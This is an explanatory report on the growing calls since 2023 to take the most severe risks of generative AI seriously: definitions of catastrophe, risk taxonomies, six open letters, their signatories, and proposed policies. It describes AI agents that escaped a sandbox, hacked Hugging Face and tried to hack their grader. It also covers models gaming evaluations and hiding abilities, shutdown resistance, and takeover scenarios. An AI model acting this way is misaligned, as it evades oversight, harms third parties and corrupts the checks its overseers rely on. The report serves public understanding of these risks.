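# Calls to take the most severe risks of generative AI seriously: the risks named, the people naming them, and the effect on policy

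## What are the most severe risks of generative AI?

Generative AI learns patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to produce text, computer code, images, sound or video. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, company heads and officials have argued that the technology's worst outcomes deserve serious attention, although they disagree widely about how likely those outcomes are. They name weapons and cyberattacks prepared with AI's help, AI systems that people can no longer stop or correct, extreme concentration of power and, at worst, human extinction.

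### How developers build a model, and why it is hard to inspect

A generative model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units loosely inspired by nerve cells. The connections between units vary in strength, and engineers call these strengths weights. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples and have it make a prediction about each one (in a language model, usually the next piece of a text). When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

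Pre-training produces a broad but rough "base model", which developers refine in post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can be based on human judgements of what a good answer looks like, or on an automatic check, such as whether a calculation is correct. Much recent progress came from post-training and from letting models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

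On its own, a model only returns an output. To make an AI agent, developers wrap the model in software, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a web browser, a command line or a memory for notes. The model outputs a proposed step, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop continues until the agent finishes or fails. A user can set a goal in ordinary language and leave the agent to work unsupervised. This is convenient but riskier than using a chatbot, because a person usually has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it does damage, whereas an agent can delete a file or send a message itself.

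Developers train generative AI models rather than writing the rules they follow. If a conventional program turns down a loan application, an engineer can look for the line of code responsible and change it. In a trained model, the equivalent is spread across a vast set of unlabelled numbers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Developers therefore learn what a model can do largely by testing it. But test results before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in use, and models have more often been able to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice. The problem is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because nobody has long experience with them. Outsiders know even less about the models that companies use only internally.

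### Where "catastrophic" begins

Writers distinguish catastrophic from existential risks, though they do not all draw the line in the same place. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people, but from which humanity can still recover. It defines an existential catastrophe as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. This includes extinction, as well as futures in which people survive under a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove or are permanently disempowered by advanced AI systems.

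Grey and Segerie apply the 10% threshold loosely. They cite the 1918 influenza pandemic as a historical case, but it killed 50 to 100 million of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive, well under a tenth, so it meets the threshold only if "affected" includes many who survived. They also list a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system, which for most nations would fall far short of the threshold.

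Definitions of the most severe risks vary. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) considers only omnicide, meaning events that kill all or almost all humans. The EU's AI Act applies the term "systemic risk" to models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", a much lower and vaguer threshold. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can therefore be compared only if they concern the same event.

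### Sorting the risks by cause

Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, began the *International AI Safety Report* to give policymakers a shared body of evidence. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for helping to develop deep learning, the method behind today's models. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) nominated members of an advisory panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

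The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers, who had full discretion over the text, recommend no particular policy. Reviewers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Some contributors disagree sharply about extreme risks. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent people raising the alarm, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who has argued that AI is a "normal technology". Agreement across such a group is meaningful, although, according to the disclaimer, readers should not attribute every statement to every contributor.

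Bengio and colleagues use the term "general-purpose AI" for broadly the same systems as generative AI, and divide its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, which other authors call misuse, covers harm that people deliberately cause with the help of AI. In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

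Malfunctions are failures that no user asked for. They range from a chatbot inventing a fact to loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues describe as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, is one way this could happen. The report cites models that exploit loopholes in their own evaluations as an early warning sign. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing in an isolated environment had reached the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. People eventually regained control, so the incident does not meet the report's definition, but it makes the earlier judgment a poor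 guide to the systems of late 2026.

The report defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread use of capable AI across a society and economy, even if every system works as designed. The evidence here mostly concerns harms well below catastrophe. For example, tens of millions of people use "AI companion" apps, and a small minority of them seem to become lonelier. Grey and Segerie, who use a similar division into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, describe much worse possible outcomes in the third class, with power concentrated in few hands and present-day values locked in permanently. Bengio and colleagues have no separate section on concentrated power, but Bengio complained in an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that the media and the public give too little attention to how companies could use AI to build monopolies, or politicians could use it to tighten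 their hold on office.

Classifying risks by cause does not show how severe they are. Malicious use includes both a fraudster with a cloned voice and a group with an engineered virus, and the warnings about catastrophe concern only the most severe risks in each class. The categories also overlap. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category, and they expect most real cases to mix several causes. For example, commercial pressure might lead a company to rush out a model that turns out to be misaligned.

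### Sorting them by intent

Critch and Tsimerman, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a mathematician at Toronto, wrote their taxonomy because people keep asking those who warn of extinction how it would happen. They first separate unintentional omnicide, the killing of all humans without any intent to kill, from cases where there was such an intent. They then divide the intentional cases by who held the intent: a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or AI itself. They place a scenario that fits several of these five categories in the first one it fits.

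In their story of unintentional omnicide, businesses hand correspondence and then most jobs to machines. Robots gain legal rights and become the world's main producers and consumers, while humans lose economic and then political influence. Farmland eventually earns more from solar panels than from crops, and most of the remaining people starve, though nobody set out to kill humanity. In the story about states, leaders show toughness by programming "red lines" into drone fleets, and one automated counterattack triggers the next until a global war kills almost everyone. In the story about institutions, robotics companies end up fighting their own governments, and one releases a lethal pathogen while keeping the vaccine to bargain with.

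Critch and Tsimerman count both cases as intentional, even though neither the states nor the company wanted everyone dead. They draw an analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who tries to kill one person but kills another instead is still a murderer.

Sorting risks by intent helps classify the drone war, which fits awkwardly in Bengio and colleagues' scheme because the weapons followed their owners' orders and the owners saw themselves as defending a border. It shows who would have to be deterred or restrained, or that there is no such culprit when the harm is unintentional. Sorting by cause is more useful to a company deciding what to test before it releases a model.

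The five categories cover every possible omnicide by logic alone, since any killing either has an intent behind it or has none, so their completeness is no evidence that any of them is likely. The stories show at most that one can describe a path from present technology to extinction, and each path depends on many steps that might not happen. Critch and Tsimerman offer the stories as possibilities to avoid, and leave out extinction through falling birth rates. Their focus on killing also excludes futures in which people live on without power, which Grey and Segerie would class as existential.

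### Warnings before 2023

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how that might happen. A machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines, and these could design better ones still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, and "superintelligence" for AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

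Half a century after Good, the concern reached the mainstream of the field. On 11 January 2015, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced an appeal from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild. It describes ending disease and poverty as not unthinkable, asks for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and does not mention extinction. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, among them Bengio, Hinton, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a leading sceptic of existential risk.

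The letter was mild because Max Tegmark, the physicist who circulated it, wanted common ground between signatories who feared for humanity's survival and others who thought the press was maligning their field, Bloomberg Business reported at the time. The longer paper attached to the letter did raise the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems. Even so, in the version published a year later, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) felt obliged to "vigorously contest" the label "anti-AI".

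Participants at a January 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles, published by the Future of Life Institute as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). One calls for planning and mitigation of "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Another calls for strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves. The principles drew 5,720 signatures but are not binding. A 2023 California resolution, available on the legislation tracker LegiScan, reproduces them.

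These appeals concerned machines that did not yet exist. The AI achievements of 2015, such as speech recognition and machine translation, came from systems built for one task each. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues report, leading general-purpose systems could pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software and answer doctoral-level science questions, none of which they could do reliably when ChatGPT launched. A single product now offered both the programming skill and the scientific knowledge that an attacker might want. Researchers could also begin to test old arguments on real systems. Bengio told Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and gave deception and cheating by models as examples of what had since appeared. Hinton said in 2023 that he expected general-purpose AI within 20 years, whereas he had previously expected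 it in 20 to 50.

### What kind of call is it?

Public warnings come in several forms, and they don't all deserve the same weight. An open letter is a short text signed by many people. The signatures show how widely a concern is shared, but they add no evidence for it, and drafters who want many signatures have reason to leave out anything the signatories might disagree about. The best-known example, a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, is one sentence long.

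An expert assessment has to address the research, including findings that contradict its conclusions. Besides Bengio and colleagues, a United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has now published its first findings. Its *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, centrally warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The two groups are not fully independent, since Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa issued the message that accompanied the panel's release. Both groups say that governments risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act early, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

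People who resign to warn about AI have seen the work up close and give up a job to speak. Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that superhuman systems able to "hack anything" would arrive soon. Such a resignation is good evidence of what one insider believes but weaker evidence that the belief is right, particularly when outsiders cannot examine what the insider saw. One advantage of testimony before a legislature is that lawmakers can question the witness and put the answers on record.

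Governments acknowledge risks in official declarations, usually in language that every signatory can accept. The standard example is the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit, whose signatories agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and named misuse, control and cybersecurity among them.

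## How have the calls grown since 2023, and what do they say?

Since ChatGPT appeared, people warning of severe AI risks have made most of their collective argument in six open letters and statements. Signatories of the first, in March 2023, wanted companies to stop training larger models for six months, while those who signed the most recent, in October 2026, want companies to keep certain models off the internet. Much of the change in between was in who was willing to sign, and several organisers chose their wording with potential signatories in mind.

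The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2015 letter on AI research, published the first of these calls, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in the month that OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company (Fortune, 2023). On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed.

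The next call of comparable reach came more than two years later, on 22 September 2025, when the journalist Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. "Red lines" here are uses or behaviours of AI that governments should forbid outright. The Future Society, the French Center for AI Safety and a research centre at Berkeley ran the campaign, according to its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The French center's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, co-wrote the textbook chapter discussed above. A month later the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute's 2023 letter had made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

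Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had backed a letter in favour of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* and the programmer Simon Willison compared the two letters. On 13 October, scientists from 34 countries published a letter on containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The broadcaster CNA and the news agency dpa-AFX, in *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, covered it.

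| Text | Organiser | Who signed, and how many | Risks, in its own words | What the signatories ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI researchers, technology founders, public figures. More than 1,100 on 29 March in Fortune's count; later 31,810 on the Future of Life Institute's page | "propaganda and untruth"; "automate away all the jobs"; "loss of control of our civilization" | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if companies refuse; audited safety protocols; new regulators |
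| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds at launch, more than 100 of them professors of AI; heads of three leading AI companies | "the risk of extinction from AI" | That the world treat this risk as "a global priority"; no particular measure |
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | Former heads of state and ministers, Nobel laureates, AI researchers. More than 200 people and 70 organisations at launch; later more than 300 and 90 | "engineered pandemics"; "widespread disinformation"; "mass unemployment"; "systematic human rights violations" | An international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with enforcement, by the end of 2026 |
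| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Scientists, faith leaders, politicians, entertainers, the public. More than 1,000 at launch according to The Decoder; later 71,390 or 134,015, depending on the page | "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment"; losses of freedom and control; "potential human extinction" | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in" |
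| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI company staff, with Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | Employees of frontier AI companies. 1,134 at launch according to The Next Web; later 1,324 according to Willison | Progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" | US support for an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development |
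| Containment letter, October 2026 | Dedicated website; press reports name no organising body | AI scientists. About 400 according to CNA, 463 according to dpa-AFX | Models that escaped "insufficiently sandboxed environments" and broke into other organisations' systems | Isolation of cyber-capable models by default; an international body to set containment standards; compulsory incident reports |

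### Why the extinction statement is one sentence long

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed a one-sentence statement because he expected it to draw a broader consensus than a letter would. People who shared the pause letter's general worry could still object to a six-month pause, to GPT-4 as the limit, or to any of the new institutions it proposed. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, as the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else learned of it when they were invited to sign. Within days the institute admitted that the signatories did not all agree with the letter "a hundred percent". Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, complained that it was "missing most technical nuance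 about where we need the pause", but he signed the one-sentence statement soon afterwards.

That sentence contains far less to object to. Its signatories agree to little more than that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a short note above it, the Center for AI Safety explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously.

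A researcher who fears a catastrophe may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to find the idea eccentric, while colleagues who share her fear keep quiet for the same reason. A public list of names can end this by making their concern common knowledge, since each of them sees the others' names and knows that they see hers. Adding clauses to the statement works against this purpose because fewer people will sign it.

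But the sentence reveals little about what its signatories believe, because it gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sign it, and so can someone who puts it at one in two. Placing AI "alongside" nuclear war could mean that it deserves comparable budgets and treaties, or only that it belongs on the same list of worries. The sentence also requires nothing of companies, so the heads of three rival developers could sign it without changing their plans.

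### From a stated priority to particular demands

The pause letter came first, and its signatories asked for more than those of any later text: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI output, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The extinction statement contained no specific demands, but later organisers put them back in. The calls therefore did not move step by step from general alarm to specific proposals, and it is more useful to compare how easily anyone could tell whether their demands had been met.

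The pause letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", had no agreed measure, and the institute could only suggest the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in. Smaller groups of scientists tried to be more exact in 2024. Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It covers systems that copy themselves without approval, seek power, mount cyberattacks on their own or hide their abilities during tests. Its signatories wanted developers to have to show that a system will not cross a line, and to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. That September, another group warned in a letter of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" and wanted countries to set up authorities that could respond to AI incidents (Fortune,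 2024).

The organisers of the Red Lines call added a deadline but did not specify the lines. Their website gives examples, such as a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and a ban on systems that people cannot immediately switch off, but the campaign does not endorse any particular one. Transformer noted the omission at launch in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The call is for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Further down the same page, however, the organisers suggest that by then states might begin a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes such lines, or issue a ministerial statement that opens negotiations. Either step could still leave an enforceable rule years away.

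The superintelligence statement calls for a "prohibition", the strongest word in any of the six texts, and sets two conditions for lifting it, but gives no test for either. The definition of superintelligence also differs between documents. On the Future of Life Institute's statement page, superintelligence outperforms all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the launch announcement, which the institute's site now dates to March 2026 (Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), it only has to outperform them at "most cognitive tasks". A company could build a system that meets the looser definition well before it builds one that meets the stricter definition.

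Russell, who signed, told the institute that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a requirement for adequate safety measures. His reading is defensible, since regulators also keep a drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe, but other signatories may well have thought they were endorsing a ban.

The institute released a poll on public buy-in with the statement. About 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race, so the 64% is a better guide to public opinion.

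"Pacing the Frontier" is milder. Its signatories want the US government to help build the means of slowing down later, but do not want anyone to slow down now. They think government help is needed because no company or country will do so alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised this distinction and the choice of "pace" over "pause", because people who doubted that it was time to slow down could still agree to prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, called the text "softpedaling". He objected in particular to the phrase "emerging risks", arguing that the public will take it to mean today's models breaking out of their test environments, while a signatory may have in mind machines that crush humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous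 on purpose but thought the signatures justified it.

The October letter makes the demand that is easiest to check. The scientists want cyber-capable models to be "air gapped" by default, meaning run on machines with no connection to outside networks, until an international body has standardised safer ways to connect them. An inspector can establish whether such a connection exists. They also want companies to report every significant containment failure to that body, which would eventually publish the reports. The demand also leaves some room for interpretation, since somebody must decide which models count as cyber-capable. But a company that sells web-browsing agents would lose business if it complied, whereas nothing in "Pacing the Frontier" would cost it anything yet. The scientists argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. Six companies had recently signed a White House accord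 that consists of such commitments and has no formal means of enforcement.

### From extinction to a list of harms

When the extinction statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once. The statement named only one risk from AI, and although its signatories cared about others, it became the standard short summary of the whole movement. Later organisers moved away from it.

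The organisers of the Red Lines call deliberately left out the word "extinction", explaining that it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about the difficulty of keeping "meaningful human control", which they regard as the step before most of the worst outcomes and which policymakers find more concrete. The omission is therefore poor evidence that anyone had grown less worried. Russell signed the call and, in a comment published with it, urged world powers to ensure that advanced AI is not the last event in human history.

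A month later the Future of Life Institute did mention extinction, but in the paragraph introducing its statement, not in the statement itself. Extinction comes last in a list that begins with people losing their economic usefulness. Neither of the 2026 texts contains the word "extinction".

The Red Lines call lists many harms, so people with different fears can sign it. A former minister who worries about disinformation and a computer scientist who worries about losing control of superintelligence can both add their names, and the text doesn't show which fear led each of them to sign. Most of the harms it lists could also fall far short of catastrophe. The organisers report that workshops in five countries have since converged "independently" on six areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and the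 safety of children. The same campaign convened those workshops, so the agreement is less independent than that word suggests. Mass unemployment, which the call names, is not among the six areas.

A call that names present harms does not necessarily win the support of people who study them. Timnit Gebru co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of language models that the pause letter cites first, but she criticised the letter for amplifying a "dystopian sci-fi scenario".

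The 2026 texts name fewer risks again, and only ones that had already happened or that companies expected soon. The staff letter concerns the automation of AI research. The October letter concerns break-ins that had already occurred, including the Hugging Face attack, and its drafters do not blame the models alone. Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risk. He and the signatories hold similar views on what caused the break-ins but differ on what will follow, as the scientists expect later ones to do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

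### Who signs

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a campaign that passed from AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres to the co-founders and chief scientists of AI companies. Much of this is right, although company heads had already joined the calls in May 2023. The larger change has been among their staff. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", as The Hill reported, and six of them withheld their names. Two years later, more than 1,100 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed.

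Speaking up had evidently become easier, but the staff were also asking the government to act in 2026, whereas in 2024 they had wanted concessions from their employers. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the 2026 letter. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a much blunter warning, signed the July letter.

Some of the shift from universities to companies among signatories comes from people changing jobs. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song were Berkeley professors when they signed the extinction statement and vice-presidents at Google and Meta when they signed "Pacing the Frontier".

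Company leaders have been selective about what they sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 sentence but not the Red Lines call, though senior staff such as the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba did. Two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the superintelligence statement at launch, by SiliconANGLE's count (2025). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then signed "Pacing the Frontier". The leaders have signed the texts that leave their current work alone. Their reason could be self-interest or a sincere belief that slowing down alone achieves nothing, a view stated in the July text, and the signatures are not enough to tell which.

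Many politicians joined the calls in 2025. The Red Lines signatories include Mary Robinson, Juan Manuel Santos and Enrico Letta, former leaders of Ireland, Colombia and Italy. Most of the politicians who signed have left office and no longer have to defend a government's position, but a few sitting legislators signed too, such as the California state senator Scott Wiener and two members of the European Parliament. A year later, American state legislators who had already sponsored AI safety laws called recent misbehaviour by AI agents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

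The Red Lines call also has the widest geographical reach of the six. Its signatories include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. The July letter's signatories, by contrast, want an international effort but work almost entirely for American companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who copied the list on the first day, counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from everywhere else.

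The superintelligence statement stands out for its political breadth within the United States. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties. Evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope also signed. In March 2026 the institute brought conservative and progressive groups together again behind a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which warns of power concentrating in unaccountable institutions. The coalition's breadth makes the cause harder to dismiss as one party's project, though its members give different reasons for supporting it. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelicals, calls building superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, while Robinson speaks of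 human rights and inequality.

### What a signature count can show

Checking names was a problem from the start. The pause letter leaked onto social media before its launch, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute now confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review each entry. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or has found a public declaration. For most names on the long list, the institute can confirm at most that the signature came with a working email address.

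The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement at its launch, and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety later put the number above 50,000. The statement's own website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters gives 134,015. The two pages may date from different days or count different petitions. Anyone may sign, so this growth measures a public campaign and has little to do with expert opinion. The Red Lines total of 300 names isn't comparable, because its organisers invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" and review every submission.

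Adding the signature totals together would count some people more than once. Bengio and Russell each signed all five of the texts open to people outside the companies, and Hinton signed four.

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, estimated what share of each company's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. He divided the signatures by the staff numbers on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google. The Google figure is probably too high, because he used a workforce of about 10,000, roughly that of Google DeepMind, while the list also includes people from other parts of Google. Only about 4% signed overall, though chief scientists and co-founders were overrepresented among them. The other 96% are not necessarily opposed, since some will not have seen the letter that day and some may have feared for their jobs. Even with two employers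 in favour, 267 of the 1,134 signatories chose to be anonymous. Finding out how common a view is among AI researchers requires putting the same question to a defined group, including people who would never sign a letter.

A signature also doesn't commit the signatory's employer. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

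Signatories of the same short text can want different things, as their comments on the "Pacing" website show. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" and thinks survival depends on slowing down together. His colleague Micah Carroll can imagine needing an indefinite ban. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they stay modest. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would rather the companies designed them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thinks a panicked response to a crisis would be worse.

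## Who is raising the alarm, and what do they want done?

People who fear the same catastrophe can want very different responses to it. Their choice depends largely on whether they think anyone can learn to control a superhuman system in time, and whether they expect rivals to match a slowdown. The mildest proposal is more safety research. Others want disclosure and outside testing, slower development or a ban on superintelligence, and a few have drafted a treaty under which inspectors would verify a worldwide halt.

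### More safety research

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for early work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Copies of one model can each learn from different data and then pool the results by sharing their weights, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly, through language. Hinton therefore expects digital systems to become more intelligent than people, and he worries because he can think of very few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He wants companies to put about a third of their computing power into safety research, and doubts that they will unless governments insist.

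Bengio worries most about agents, since a system trained to achieve goals may resist anyone who gets in its way. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without having goals of its own and could vet the actions that other systems propose. Stuart Russell would let machines have goals but keep them uncertain about what people want. A machine with a fixed objective will tend to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off, but an uncertain one should let them correct it.

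Nobody has yet shown that either design works at the scale of a frontier model, and companies have commercial reasons to keep selling agents. All three scientists also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so they evidently do not think research alone is enough.

### Disclosure and outside scrutiny

Legislators who take the warnings seriously have mostly started by requiring disclosure. In California, state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. With such a law, legislators do not have to decide which models are dangerous, but they rely on companies to report in good faith. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework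 to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published six months after ChatGPT's release, proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The authority would inspect the largest AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year. But it intended these measures for future systems, and considered the risks of existing ones comparable to those of other internet technologies.

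Paul Christiano thinks the dangerous period may now be close. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human ratings. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, where he sits on the committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

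His argument has two parts, as reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026). First, once AI systems can do all of AI research, recursive self-improvement could outweigh diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Six months could then bring more algorithmic progress than the years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Second, reinforcement learning may reward agents for gathering resources, undermining human control, and hiding what they do. Faster progress would leave less time to notice and correct such behavior.

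Christiano admits that the evidence for such an acceleration is very uncertain, and he forecasts that full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. He joined OpenAI because he thinks it could still reduce the risk significantly, but he asks outsiders to judge it and its rivals by behaviour they can verify. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety.

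### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought in 2023 that slowing AI development made little sense. The models of the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) explains why he changed his mind. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, he writes, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors.

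Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same misalignment, which he thinks could, within six to twelve months, take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Much depends on how quickly defenders, who can also use AI, fix the weaknesses such a swarm would exploit.

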